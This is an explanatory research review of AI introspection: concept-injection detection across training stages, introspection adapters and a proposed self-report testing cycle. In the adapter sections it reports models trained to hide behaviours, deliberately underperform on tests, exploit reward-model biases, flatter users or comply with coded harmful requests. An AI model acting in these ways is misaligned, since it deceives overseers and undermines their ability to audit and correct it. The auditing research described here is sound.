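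An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported noticing a thought before using the word. Otherwise, the model could infer the planted concept from its own answer, since a model with "dust" in its activations tends to write about dust.

Lindsey also requires that the report come from a representation of the internal state, not just from a tendency to say the word. He concedes that he did not directly demonstrate that his experiments met this requirement, which is close to the condition Singh and colleagues set for introspection.

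### Why false alarms matter as much as hits

Researchers include control trials with no planted concept because a model that always answered "yes" would appear to detect every planted one. The hit rate is the share of "yes" answers when a concept is planted, and the false-alarm rate is the share when none is.

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, measured both rates for Google's Gemma 3 27B. The last column shows how often a "yes" would be right if half the trials contained a concept.

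| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Hits | False alarms | Share of "yes" answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.5% to 41.7% | 42.3% | about 49% |
| Chat model | 10.8% | 0% | 100% |
| Chat model with its refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 90% |

The base model has nearly four times as many hits as the chat model, but its "yes" answers are no more accurate than chance. The chat model misses most concepts but is right whenever it reports one. Researchers often subtract the false alarm rate from the hit rate, which gives about zero for the base model and 10.8 points for the chat model.

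### Claude models with different post-training

The finished Claude models raised no false alarms in 100 control trials. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best, detecting and naming the concept in about 20% of trials. That figure is slightly inflated because it comes from the layer and strength that worked best.

Lindsey also tested models that had only been pre-trained. They raised many false alarms, and none scored above zero once he subtracted these. He then compared finished models with "helpful-only" versions, which start from the same pre-trained model but are post-trained differently, to avoid refusals. Some helpful-only versions raised many false alarms. However, several older Claude models were reluctant to take part in the test, and their helpful-only versions did better. The same pre-trained model could therefore do well or badly depending on its post-training.

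These comparisons show only the end of each training process. To see when the ability appears, researchers need checkpoints from along the way.

### OLMo at four stages

Macar and colleagues tested OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model with public checkpoints from each stage of training. After pre-training, the model went through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. It then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and finally reinforcement learning.

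DPO makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one:

L = −ln σ(β × [(ln p(y₁) − ln p₀(y₁)) − (ln p(y₂) − ln p₀(y₂))])

Here y₁ is the preferred answer, y₂ is the rejected one, p is the probability the current model gives an answer, and p₀ is the probability the model gave it before this stage. σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β is a setting. At the start, the square bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training raises ln p(y₁) by 5 and lowers ln p(y₂) by 5, the bracket becomes 10, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.31.

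The researchers plotted the hit and false-alarm rates for all four checkpoints but gave scores only for the middle two. The table combines those scores with the researchers' descriptions of the other two.

| Stage | False alarms | Hits | Detected and correctly named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | High | No better than false alarms | No figure |
| Supervised fine-tuning | High | 11.5 points below false alarms | 1.7% |
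| Preference training (DPO) | About 0% | About 10% | 3.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | No figure | No figure | No figure |

A score below zero means that the model claimed to detect a thought less often when one was planted than when none was. The cause is probably garbled answers, not a reversed ability. Strong steering garbles answers, and the program that judged them counted garbled answers as failures to detect. A model that said "yes" at random would therefore score below zero.

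Preference training raised the score by about 21 points, to +9.8, but more than half of that gain could come from the model no longer raising false alarms. After this training, the model had few hits, and it correctly named the concept in only about a third of them.

Reinforcement learning, the last stage, is the most relevant to whether the ability survives an update, because it is the only one after the ability appeared. Macar and colleagues call DPO the first stage with near-zero false alarms and moderate detection, which suggests the ability lasted through reinforcement learning. They don't give a number for how much it grew or shrank.

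### What preference training contributed

Comparing released checkpoints can't show whether the data or the training method caused a change, because both differ between stages. Macar and colleagues therefore started from the supervised checkpoint and trained LoRA adapters on the same 5,000 preference pairs in different ways.

| Further training of the supervised checkpoint | Hits minus false alarms |
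|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | +14.4 |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | −0.3 |
| DPO with preferences randomly shuffled | +0.6 |
| DPO with preferences reversed | −21.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers | −13.5 |

Comparing good and bad answers seems to matter more than seeing good ones. The subject of the data mattered less. Pairs about only code raised the score to +8.3, and pairs about only following instructions raised it to +10.5, so ordinary training on unrelated subjects can give a model some ability to detect planted concepts. But changing a single setting, β, prevented this.

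The effect was weaker in Gemma. The base model scored +4.6 at best after preference training, while Google's finished chat model scored +38.2. Something else in Google's training must account for most of the difference.

Macar and colleagues also found features inside Gemma that push the model to answer "No" by default. A planted concept activates many other features, which together suppress the "No" features. When the researchers reset the "No" features to their usual values, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The main "No" feature responded much less clearly in the base model, so post-training seems to have developed this mechanism, not just revealed it.

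### Abilities that later training hides or spoils

A model may detect a planted concept and still deny it. Chat models often learn to say that they have no thoughts or feelings, and Macar and colleagues suspected that this habit suppressed true reports. When they edited Gemma's activations to remove the direction most associated with refusing harmful requests, the hit rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, as shown in the first table. In another experiment, they trained a single vector to add to the model's activations on every input. This raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points with no false alarms. Such a small change probably amplified an ability the model already had.

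Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found similar signs in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Even when these models denied detecting anything, their middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than without a planted concept, but the later layers suppressed this signal. So if a model's detection rate falls after an update, a developer can't tell from its answers alone whether it has lost the ability to detect planted concepts or learned to deny detecting them.

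The best evidence on later training comes from an appendix by Macar and colleagues, who trained five finished chat models further on sets of about 1,000 preference pairs. Pairs that favoured claiming some functional equivalent of feelings over denying it improved detection in all five models and added few false alarms. Pairs that favoured an emotional tone sharply increased false alarms. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data often left models claiming to detect thoughts whether or not any had been planted.

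So a change in how a model talks about itself can improve or ruin its score. The confidence studies likewise found that instruction tuning made models overconfident about their own answers. But every training set here except the random-pair control changed how the model talked, so the experiment doesn't show what a typical update would do.

### Training detection directly

Some researchers train models to detect planted concepts. Rivera (2025), in *Training Introspective Behavior*, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on new concepts from 0.4% to 85% and cut its false alarms from 6.7% to zero. Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models on 500 concepts, along with no-injection trials, random-noise trials and ordinary instructions. On 121 new concepts, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, improved from 7.9% to 95.5% detection, named 71.2% of the concepts and raised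 no false alarms. Llama 3 8B reached only 43.3%.

This training can badly damage a model's other abilities. Rivera and Africa showed the trade-off by weakening the adapter for Gemma 2 9B in steps.

| Adapter strength | Detection | Score on GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 13.0% |
| 90% | 100% | 33.2% |
| 70% | 77% | 66.5% |
| 50% | 43% | 78.1% |
| 0% | 0% | 82.8% |

In Qwen 2.5 32B, the training also raised compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 23%, even with nothing planted.

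Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, trained small Llama models to say which of ten sentences they had disturbed with an injection. The 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 9.6%, about chance, to 60.6%. They say the skill carried over to judging which of two sentences had the stronger injection, where average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%. But chance on that task is 50%, so this result is weak evidence of a general skill.

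In their main experiments, neither Rivera and Africa nor Hahami and colleagues trained the model further on something unrelated and then repeated the test. Weakening an adapter isn't a substitute, because further training would also change the weights in other ways. But detection fell steeply between 90% and 50% adapter strength, which suggests that losing part of the training could matter a great deal.

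*Introspection at scale*, an informal blog post, comes closer to comparing successive stages by testing a Qwen coding model and a copy further trained on insecure code. Neither refused to answer the questions about planted concepts, while a general-purpose Qwen model of the same size refused 43.9% of the time. The extra training didn't bring refusals back, but refusal rates don't measure whether the answers are correct.

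### What a "yes" means

Planting a concept may make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Hahami and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it detected an injected thought, along with unrelated questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, planting a concept raised the model's tendency to say "yes" almost equally for both kinds of question (correlation 0.999). Lindsey ran a similar check on Opus 4.1 and found no such increase, so the problem may be limited to smaller or differently trained models.

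Lederman and Mahowald made the check harder by asking questions that resembled the real one. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had an injected thought as to say so about itself. Even at a layer and injection strength where it was more likely to say so about itself, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It still detected its own planted concepts at a higher rate there, so a general tendency to agree explains only part of the result.

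They also argue that a model detects that something is unusual without identifying what it is. Three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", whichever concept was planted. In another experiment, putting the concept's name into the conversation before asking the question improved naming much more than detection, so the two probably depend on different processes. When a model names the right concept, the vector may simply have made that word more likely.

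If they are right, the ability that appeared in OLMo is more like an alarm than a report of what the model is thinking. The ability that Rivera and Africa trained seems more specific. Their Gemma model ignored random vectors 94% of the time, and it failed to detect concept vectors that pointed in very different directions from those in its training. So evidence about one ability may not apply to the other.

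Detection rates also depend on the settings. The forum post *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials, but Lederman and Mahowald found detection rates of up to 31.7% in the same model after searching many layers and strengths and keeping only the strengths where detection was high. The wording of the prompt can matter too. Gemma gave no false alarms when the prompt numbered the trials from 1 to 10, but it reliably claimed to detect apples when the prompt said "Trial 30".

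### How far a sequence of checkpoints can be trusted

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, found that a closely related model, OLMo 3 32B, could identify a disturbed sentence much earlier in training. They disturbed one of nine sentences and asked the model which it was, so it couldn't succeed by always saying "yes". They also trained a probe to find the sentence from the model's activations.

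After 8.4 billion tokens (chunks of text) of pre-training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance, 11.1%. By the end of pre-training, the model's answers were already right 89.6% of the time. The information was in the activations long before the model could report it, and some was there even before training, when the weights were random and the probe scored 37.2%. The researchers conclude that success at this task needn't mean that a model can inspect its own computation more generally.

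This doesn't contradict the finding that yes-or-no detection appears with preference training, and Rubin and colleagues say they didn't test that finding. Choosing among nine sentences is a different task from deciding whether anything has happened. A base model could use a disturbance to choose a sentence but lack the default "No" that makes a "yes" informative.

Their results raise a problem for comparisons between checkpoints. When they disturbed layer 6 instead of layer 0, the finished base model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%. If training changes which layer is most sensitive, accuracy at a fixed layer can fall even though the model has not lost the ability. Macar and colleagues partly guarded against this by testing OLMo at three layers and four strengths.

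The OLMo checkpoints show that ordinary training steps can give a model the ability to report an internal disturbance, even when the data contain no mention of one. The Gemma experiments show that later training can hide that ability or make the model report disturbances that aren't there. Only one model family has been tested at each successive stage of post-training. Testing a second family with public checkpoints, at many layers and strengths after each stage, would show whether preference training matters in general or only in OLMo's recipe.

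## Adapters that make a fine-tuned model report what changed

Ordinary training can give a model the ability to report on itself or hide that ability, so a developer can't assume the ability will survive an update. Some researchers therefore train a single LoRA adapter, called an introspection adapter, that works on many fine-tuned versions of a model. When a developer adds the adapter to one of these versions, the model describes what its fine-tuning taught it.

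The adapter has to make the fine-tuned model report how it differs from the original. Researchers usually count a report as correct if it names a behaviour they deliberately trained into the model.

### An early version that learned one kind of change

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe a method called Diff Interpretation Tuning in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. They fine-tuned 4,760 copies of a small model. Each copy learned to bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, only when the prompt began with a secret code. They then trained an adapter on 4,660 of the copies to answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" and tested it on the other 100. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for similarity to the real topic. For Qwen3-4B, the average score was 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it.

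The skill was very narrow. The adapter scored 1.25 on models that had learned invented news stories, and an adapter trained on those models scored 1.22 on hidden topics. The researchers also trained adapters to name the secret code instead of the topic, but these failed on all 100 test copies of each of five models. Goel and colleagues suggest that a model can describe a hidden behaviour by setting off a variant of it, but that naming the code requires working backwards through the step that detects it. Shen and colleagues' models had similar trouble naming their triggers.

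### How introspection adapters learn

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used larger models, mainly Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and a much wider range of behaviours. The work had three steps.

They began by making 682 copies of the model with known behaviours in eight categories. One copy played down fire risks, another always chose the cheapest home, and another introduced mistakes when asked to correct spelling. For most categories, they told the original model to act out the behaviour, used a judge model to discard answers that didn't show it, and fine-tuned a copy on the rest. They also removed some clues, for example by rewriting answers that stated the rule the copy was following.

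They then trained one adapter across the copies, using this loss:

L(A) = −E[ln p(y | x; M + Δᵢ + A)]

M is the original model, Δᵢ is the frozen change that turned M into copy i, and A is the adapter, the only part that training adjusts. x is a general question, such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics, and y is a first-person description of the copy's behaviour. Because A is the same for every copy, it has to make the answer depend on Δᵢ and can't succeed by memorising one description.

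The third step was meant to reduce invented reports. The researchers used the adapter to describe the 10% of behaviours they had held back from the second step, and a judge scored each description from 1 to 10. They then paired descriptions that scored at least 7 with ones that scored at least 2 points lower, counting the true description as a 10 and descriptions of unrelated behaviours as a 1. They trained the adapter to prefer the higher-scoring description in each pair, using direct preference optimisation, the method that gave OLMo its ability to detect planted concepts.

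Preference training made the adapter name the right behaviour more often, especially on unfamiliar models. Shenoy and colleagues think this is because the adapter invents fewer behaviours. But their comparison used only models that had a behaviour to report, so it doesn't measure how often the adapter invents one when there is none. They acknowledge that false reports remain common. When they added the adapter to the original Llama model, many of the behaviours it reported came from the training set.

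The training descriptions also give the behaviour the researchers tried to implant, whether or not the training worked. Some copies never showed the intended behaviour in tests, particularly those that had seen it in only 6% to 15% of their training examples. Removing these copies made no significant difference to the results. An adapter trained this way may therefore report what a model was trained to do, even when the model doesn't do it.

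### Finding hidden behaviours

The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models, each with one of 14 concerning behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. Each model learned its behaviour from example conversations or invented documents, and was then trained in one of two ways not to admit it.

An AI agent investigated each model by chatting with it and using one or more auditing tools, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded if any guess was right. With the introspection adapter, it succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that reads a model's internals.

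This test is easier than asking a model once, because it allows ten guesses and uses a capable investigator. The adapter's own answers included the right behaviour at least once for 50 of the 56 models, but often only a minority of the answers did. Shenoy and colleagues report rates of 22% and 26% for two AuditBench behaviours, using an adapter without the preference stage.

The researchers also tried the adapter on models from other studies:

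- Nine models had learned to answer harmful requests when both the request and the answer were in code. A program condensed the adapter's answers into five guesses, and at least one was right in 57.8% of runs. The adapter picked up the loss of refusals but never mentioned the code.
- One model had learned to exploit 52 biases in the reward models used to train AI systems, such as a preference for particular phrasings. It admitted 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without. It never said that it was trying to please reward models, which was the aim behind all 52.
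- Two models deliberately did badly on tests, and human investigators had failed to identify them. With an adapter, 33.0% of their answers claimed some kind of deliberate underperformance. The same was true of 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models that don't underperform.

The result for the last pair is weak evidence, because a claim about twice as common in guilty models only doubles the odds that a model is guilty. The models also usually got the details wrong. They tended to say they answered questions on some subject incorrectly unless the prompt contained a password, which is how the underperforming copies in the training set behaved.

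### Model size and training mix

Shenoy and colleagues consider model size the most important of their three changes to Goel and colleagues' method. They trained adapters on the same data for three sizes of Qwen3, without the preference stage, and tested them on new behaviours from familiar categories. The share of correct reports rose from 37.7% with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% with 14 billion. Without an adapter, it stayed below 10% at every size, so model size alone does not explain the increase.

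Training on more categories of behaviour helped up to a point. With Qwen3-14B, going from one category to seven raised the rate of correct reports on familiar categories from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, the rate rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then levelled off.

When the researchers added copies that played harmless roles, such as a careful medical expert, to the adapter's training set, its average rate of correct reports on AuditBench models with harmful traits fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. They suspect that many similar harmless examples biased the adapter toward reporting harmless behaviour. If so, its reports depend partly on which behaviours were common in its training set, and a developer would need to know that mix to interpret them.

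### Side effects that nobody intended

Most developers who fine-tune a model aren't trying to implant a secret behaviour, but the training can have side effects. For example, a model trained on customer-service conversations may refuse fewer dangerous requests. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida and colleagues tested whether adapters can report such side effects.

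The researchers downloaded 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models. They gave these models and the two originals 1,523 unsafe prompts in 13 categories, such as cyberattacks, fraud and copyright infringement. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmful compliance. For example, if the original averaged 1.4 on cyberattacks and a fine-tuned version averaged 1.9, the shift was +0.5 and the correct report was that the model had become riskier. These labels come from measured behaviour, so they avoid the problem of copies that never learned what they were trained to learn.

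The researchers sorted the shifts into five labels, from "substantially safer" to "substantially riskier". They trained adapters on nine categories and kept four for testing. They also kept some models for testing, and made sure that no one had uploaded both a test model and a training model.

They compared two designs. At each layer, the original weights W₀ turn an input x into an output W₀x, and the fine-tuning adds a change Δh. A standard introspection adapter adds a third term:

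h = W₀x + Δh + BAx

A and B are the adapter's weights. Its term depends only on x, so it sees what fine-tuning did in earlier layers but not what it is doing in this one. The delta-aware adapter takes the original output and the change as separate inputs:

h = W₀x + B[A₁N(W₀x) ; A₂N(Δh)]

N rescales each input to a standard size, and the semicolon joins the two results end to end. In this design, Δh now reaches the rest of the model only through the adapter, instead of going straight into the layer's output.

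Yoshida and colleagues scored the reports on accuracy and macro-F1, which gives rare labels as much weight as common ones. They computed both scores for the direction of the shift alone and for all five labels. The table averages these four scores over both original models.

| Method | New models, familiar categories | Familiar models, new categories | New models, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|
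| Random guessing | 24.8 | 26.1 | 25.6 |
| Always the commonest training label | 39.5 | 30.4 | 33.7 |
| Fine-tuned model, no adapter | 12.9 | 14.6 | 14.9 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 48.5 | 54.1 | 36.8 |
| Standard adapter | 51.9 | 49.4 | 35.3 |
| Delta-aware adapter | 52.1 | 52.3 | 41.3 |

Without an adapter, the models did worse than random guessing, so asking them directly would mislead a developer. Both adapters did clearly better on familiar categories. When the models and the categories were both new, the standard adapter barely beat always giving the most common label.

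The delta-aware adapter's advantage on the new categories comes mostly from Qwen, where its four scores average 46.6, against 32.9 for always giving the most common label. On Gemma, the two figures are nearly equal, at 36.0 and 34.5. The new categories are also the hardest to label reliably, because three of the four contain only 20 to 35 prompts, so a few odd answers could change the label.

The probe beat both adapters on familiar models with new categories. Yoshida and colleagues accept that classification alone gives no clear reason to prefer an adapter, but an adapter can also write a description. They asked for free-form accounts of how each model had changed and had a judge compare them with ten reference reports. In every setting, adapters greatly improved these accounts, and the delta-aware design did best.

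### A separate reader for weight updates

Chen, Lin and Shao (2026), in *Imprint Reader*, train a full copy of Qwen3-14B, called the Reader, to describe updates made to the original. They add a frozen update to the Reader and ask what the update taught, without hinting at the subject.

Chen and colleagues made each update by fine-tuning the original model on eight examples of a single fact or habit. They kept only updates that had demonstrably taught the item, so if the Reader fails on one, the reason can't be that the model learned nothing. The Reader trained on 8,592 facts and 8,592 habits. A quarter of each training batch consisted of empty or random updates, for which the correct answer was that nothing meaningful had changed. These controls address the invented reports that Shenoy and colleagues struggled with, but Chen and colleagues show only that the training loss on them fell quickly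 and don't report how often the finished Reader makes false claims.

The Reader gave 100 answers for each of 100 new facts and 100 new habits. At least one answer was fully correct for 2% of the facts and 16% of the habits. A developer would still have to work out which of the 100 answers to believe.

A second test suggests that the Reader extracts more from an update than its written descriptions show. Chen and colleagues measured how probable the Reader found the true description with the right update attached, with another item's update attached, and with none. Compared with no update, the right update lowered the loss by 0.223 per token and the other item's update lowered it by 0.097. The difference of 0.126 is specific to the right update and makes each token of the true description about 13% more probable on average.

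### Many updates and reinforcement learning

These adapters all learn from changes to one fixed original. In continual learning, the changes add up:

θₙ = θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ

θ₀ is the original weights and τₙ is the change from the nth update. An adapter added to the latest version works with the total and has no access to the separate steps. That is an advantage if the developer wants to know what the model does now. If the second update teaches flattery and the ninth removes it, there should be nothing left to report. But the total won't show what the latest update did. To find out, the developer would have to compare reports from before and after it, and with reports as unreliable as these, many of the differences would be noise.

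Some of Shenoy and colleagues' test models had been through several stages of training. The nine that used code had first learned the code from 20,000 examples and then learned to comply with harmful requests from 317 more. The AuditBench models first acquired a behaviour and then learned to conceal it. The adapter also worked on these models, so it doesn't need the change to come from a single round of fine-tuning. But months of updates would involve far more than two or three stages, and the changes here served only one or two planned purposes. When a model had learned 52 behaviours, the adapter got it to report fewer than a third.

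A developer could instead retrain the adapter on a more recent version of the model. Shenoy and colleagues tested something close to this by starting from two AuditBench models and training a new adapter on further copies of each, without teaching it to report the behaviour already there. Correct reports of that behaviour fell from 22–26% to 8–10%. Starting from a newer version keeps each new change small but makes older behaviours harder to detect.

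Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, examined how adapters cope with models fine-tuned in unfamiliar ways. They found that ordinary introspection adapters memorise their training copies within a few hundred steps. Their remedy is to average the weights of two copies and train the adapter to describe the mixture:

θ = λθᵢ + (1 − λ)θⱼ

Combining half the change from a copy that flatters with half the change from one that plays down fire risks (λ = 0.5) gives a model that tends to do a little of both. Mixing needs no extra fine-tuning, and on Qwen3-14B versions of the AuditBench models it raised the share of correct reports from about 15% to about 20%. These mixtures look somewhat like a model after several updates, so they might also prepare an adapter for accumulated changes, but Boëlle and colleagues designed them for variety in training methods.

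The method helped little where the test models differed most from the training copies. For AuditBench models that learned from invented documents and then learned concealment through a form of preference training, the gain was 0.36 points, and the ordinary adapter barely improved on no adapter. Boëlle and colleagues say that larger changes in training method, such as from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning, remain difficult. Since developers now do much of their later training with reinforcement learning, an adapter trained only on copies made by supervised fine-tuning may fail on the updates that matter most.

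### Whose knowledge the report expresses

When a model with an adapter accurately reports on itself, the adapter could be helping it express self-knowledge it already has. Or the adapter could be measuring the model, as a thermometer can measure a fever the patient doesn't know about.

How the parts are combined doesn't settle whether a model is reporting on itself or inspecting another model's update. Shenoy and colleagues describe a fine-tuned model that reports on itself with the help of an adapter, while Chen and colleagues describe a Reader that inspects another model's update. But both add together the original weights, the change from fine-tuning and the change from training on reports. The order of addition doesn't affect the result, so the same network could fit either description.

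The best evidence that the model already has the knowledge is how little an adapter needs to add. When Shenoy and colleagues replaced the full adapter on Qwen3-14B with a single vector added at one layer, the model still made 2.38 times as many correct reports as it did with nothing added. The smallest possible adapter on one layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. The vector is the same for every model, so it can't contain a description of each one, and those details must come from the fine-tuned model.

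They also looked at which words the model's activations favoured at each layer. In a copy trained to attach safety warnings to every sentence, words about hazards and protective gear appeared in the middle layers even without an adapter, but faded before they could affect the answer. With a small adapter, these words lasted to the final layer. This resembles Lederman and Mahowald's finding that later layers can suppress a signal that the middle layers carry.

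The evidence for the instrument view comes mainly from the adapters' mistakes. Their false reports repeat behaviours from the training set, and their descriptions of deliberate underperformance copy its format. Goel and colleagues' adapters that were trained on topics didn't work at all on news stories. If the adapters simply let models say what they know about themselves, a change of subject shouldn't matter so much.

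Chen and colleagues' Reader provides similar evidence. They used it to calculate which weights matter for a description such as "maintain clear safety boundaries", then set 0.5% of the candidate rows of weights in the original Qwen3-14B to zero. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 57.9% to 64.1%. When the description was of relaxed refusals, they fell to 55.4%. The same calculation on the untrained model didn't distinguish between the two descriptions, so the link between words and weights came at least partly from training on reports.

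The delta-aware adapter fits the instrument view best, because the fine-tuning change never acts on the model in the usual way. The original network generates the report from information that the adapter has extracted from the change. Yoshida and colleagues also tried letting the change act normally. Five-label macro-F1 on new Qwen models and categories was 26.6 when it did and 32.5 when it did not. The 26.6 score varied by 7.4 points between runs, so the two may not really differ, but there is no sign that the model needed to behave like its fine-tuned version to describe it.

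Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that their adapters produce introspection in Binder and colleagues' sense, which would require showing that a second model with the same information does worse. Boëlle and colleagues mention a method called LoRAcles that could serve as a comparison. It compresses a weight change and feeds it to a language model trained to describe such changes. If that model did as well as the fine-tuned model, even when built from an unrelated model, the fine-tuned model would have no special access to its own changes that further training could remove.

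Whichever view is right, researchers need to check that a report depends on what it describes. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) calls it causal bypass when a model scores well on reports without using the signal they describe. Researchers can test for this by changing the signal artificially, for instance by setting a neuron's activation to a random value, and seeing whether the report changes with it. Chen and colleagues ran a version of this test when they swapped one update for another, and their Reader passed by a small margin.

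Atkinson and colleagues found that, in models that misreported their preferences, the weights that mattered most for the report were around layer 38 and those that mattered most for the choices were around layer 49. Researchers could test whether reports and behaviour are similarly separated in models with introspection adapters. A report that shared weights with the behaviour it describes would be more likely to stay accurate after a later update.

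## Testing and retraining self-knowledge at every update

Researchers have changed models once or twice and then checked the models' self-reports, but nobody appears to have kept a model's self-reports accurate through a long series of updates. One proposal is for developers to treat self-knowledge like any other ability that an update can damage, testing it after every update and retraining it when it gets worse. Whether this is practical depends on how, and how often, developers change the models that people use.

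### How deployed models change

Most chatbots don't learn from their conversations. Developers adjust the weights in big chunks before release, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, so telling a chatbot that it did well won't change it. According to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*, Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik argue in a March 2026 paper that AI systems stop learning after release, and that engineers have to collect new data and retrain them when conditions change.

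Developers replace a model with a new version, sometimes under the same name. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant on 5 May 2026, adjusted it a few weeks later to make its answers easier to read, and then adjusted it again (9to5Mac, *OpenAI just updated how ChatGPT’s most-used model works again, details here*). When it made the first adjustment, OpenAI also gave 30 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT and 90 days' notice for o3 (The Decoder, *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade*).

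One model name can also refer to two versions at the same time. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026 for its work and coding products. Six days later it began releasing a version tuned for everyday chat, without changing the first one, according to Exame's *ChatGPT fica melhor em ler fotos e comparar preços com GPT-6.2 Sol* (2026). Results from testing one version's self-reports may not apply to the other.

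Companies also retire models quickly. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list GPT-5.6 Sol as entering ChatGPT on 9 July, and unwire.hk's *ChatGPT 對話分頁換上 GPT-6.2 Sol 付費先用 舊模型 12 月 23 日退役* (2026) reports that OpenAI will retire it on 23 December.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, updates its coding model Composer much more often. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe this form of continual learning in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint and turns the users' reactions into rewards. It then updates all the weights, tests for regressions, and releases the new checkpoint if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints in a day.

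Developers publish comparisons between versions of a model, but of abilities other than self-knowledge. In October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model in the free version of ChatGPT, three weeks after launch to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors on all six of OpenAI's measures. Its score on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health questions, fell from 27.2 to 22.8, and its score on MentalHealthBench fell from 51.73 to 48.68. The new MentalHealthBench score has a standard error of about 0.97. If the old score was about as uncertain, the drop is a little over twice its standard error. OpenAI's release note did not compare how much the two versions flattered users, although reducing flattery was one of the update's aims.

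Neither Cursor's post nor the coverage of OpenAI's updates mentions a test of whether a model's descriptions of itself match what it does. No developer seems to publish results from such a test for successive versions, though the full system cards (the technical reports that accompany new models) may contain some that the coverage left out. In August 2026 OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, but that section sets a goal for self-reports and does not measure them.

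### One possible cycle

The cycle below combines controls from several studies. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. The developer writes fresh prompts and runs both the old and the new checkpoint on them. Running each prompt twice shows which answers aren't repeatable, and the developer drops those prompts.
2. In separate conversations, each checkpoint predicts some property of its own answers, such as the first word.
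3. The developer picks out the prompts on which that property changed, and scores the new checkpoint's predictions on them against both the new answers and the old ones.
4. The new checkpoint answers the same questions about "a capable AI assistant" instead of itself. This is the generic-subject control that Blandfort and Pawar used.
5. If accuracy has fallen by more than a limit set in advance, the developer retrains the model on predictions labelled with its current answers.
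6. The developer measures behaviour again on a second set of fresh prompts, because the retraining may have changed it.

The developer should compare each new checkpoint with the last one whose self-reports passed the test, which isn't always the previous one. Suppose the model is updated every five hours and each update changes only 0.5% of its answers. A test with 4,000 prompts would include only about 20 whose answers changed, and an accuracy near 50% on those 20 would have a 95% margin of error of about 22 points. Comparing with the last approved checkpoint lets changes accumulate until there are enough to measure.

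Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the developer runs four tests a day, the chance of at least one in a week is 1 − 0.95²⁸, or about 76%. Since each alarm triggers retraining, a developer that updates its model often needs a stricter limit for raising an alarm or fewer tests.

### A round in invented numbers

Suppose a developer has 4,000 prompts that ask for the next item in a list or the rest of a sentence. An update changes the first word of the model's answer on 400 of them. The table gives the scores on those 400 prompts.

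| Prediction | Scored against | Right | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old checkpoint, about itself | Its own answers | 240 | 60% |
| New checkpoint, about itself | Its own answers | 180 | 45% |
| New checkpoint, about itself | The old checkpoint's answers | 120 | 30% |
| New checkpoint, about a capable AI assistant | The new checkpoint's answers | 140 | 35% |

The standard error of a share p measured on n prompts is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a share of 45% measured on 400 prompts, it is about 2.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 50%.

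The new checkpoint's accuracy should be compared with the old checkpoint's 60%, because both were measured on the same prompts, near-ties included. Accuracy has fallen by 15 points. To estimate the uncertainty in that drop, the developer counts the prompts on which only one of the two predictions was right. Suppose the old checkpoint alone was right on 110 and the new one alone on 50. With 400 prompts, the standard error of the difference is √(160 − 60²/400)/400, or about 3 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the drop is 9 to 21 points. The developer had decided to retrain if the whole interval lay above 5 points, so they retrain the model.

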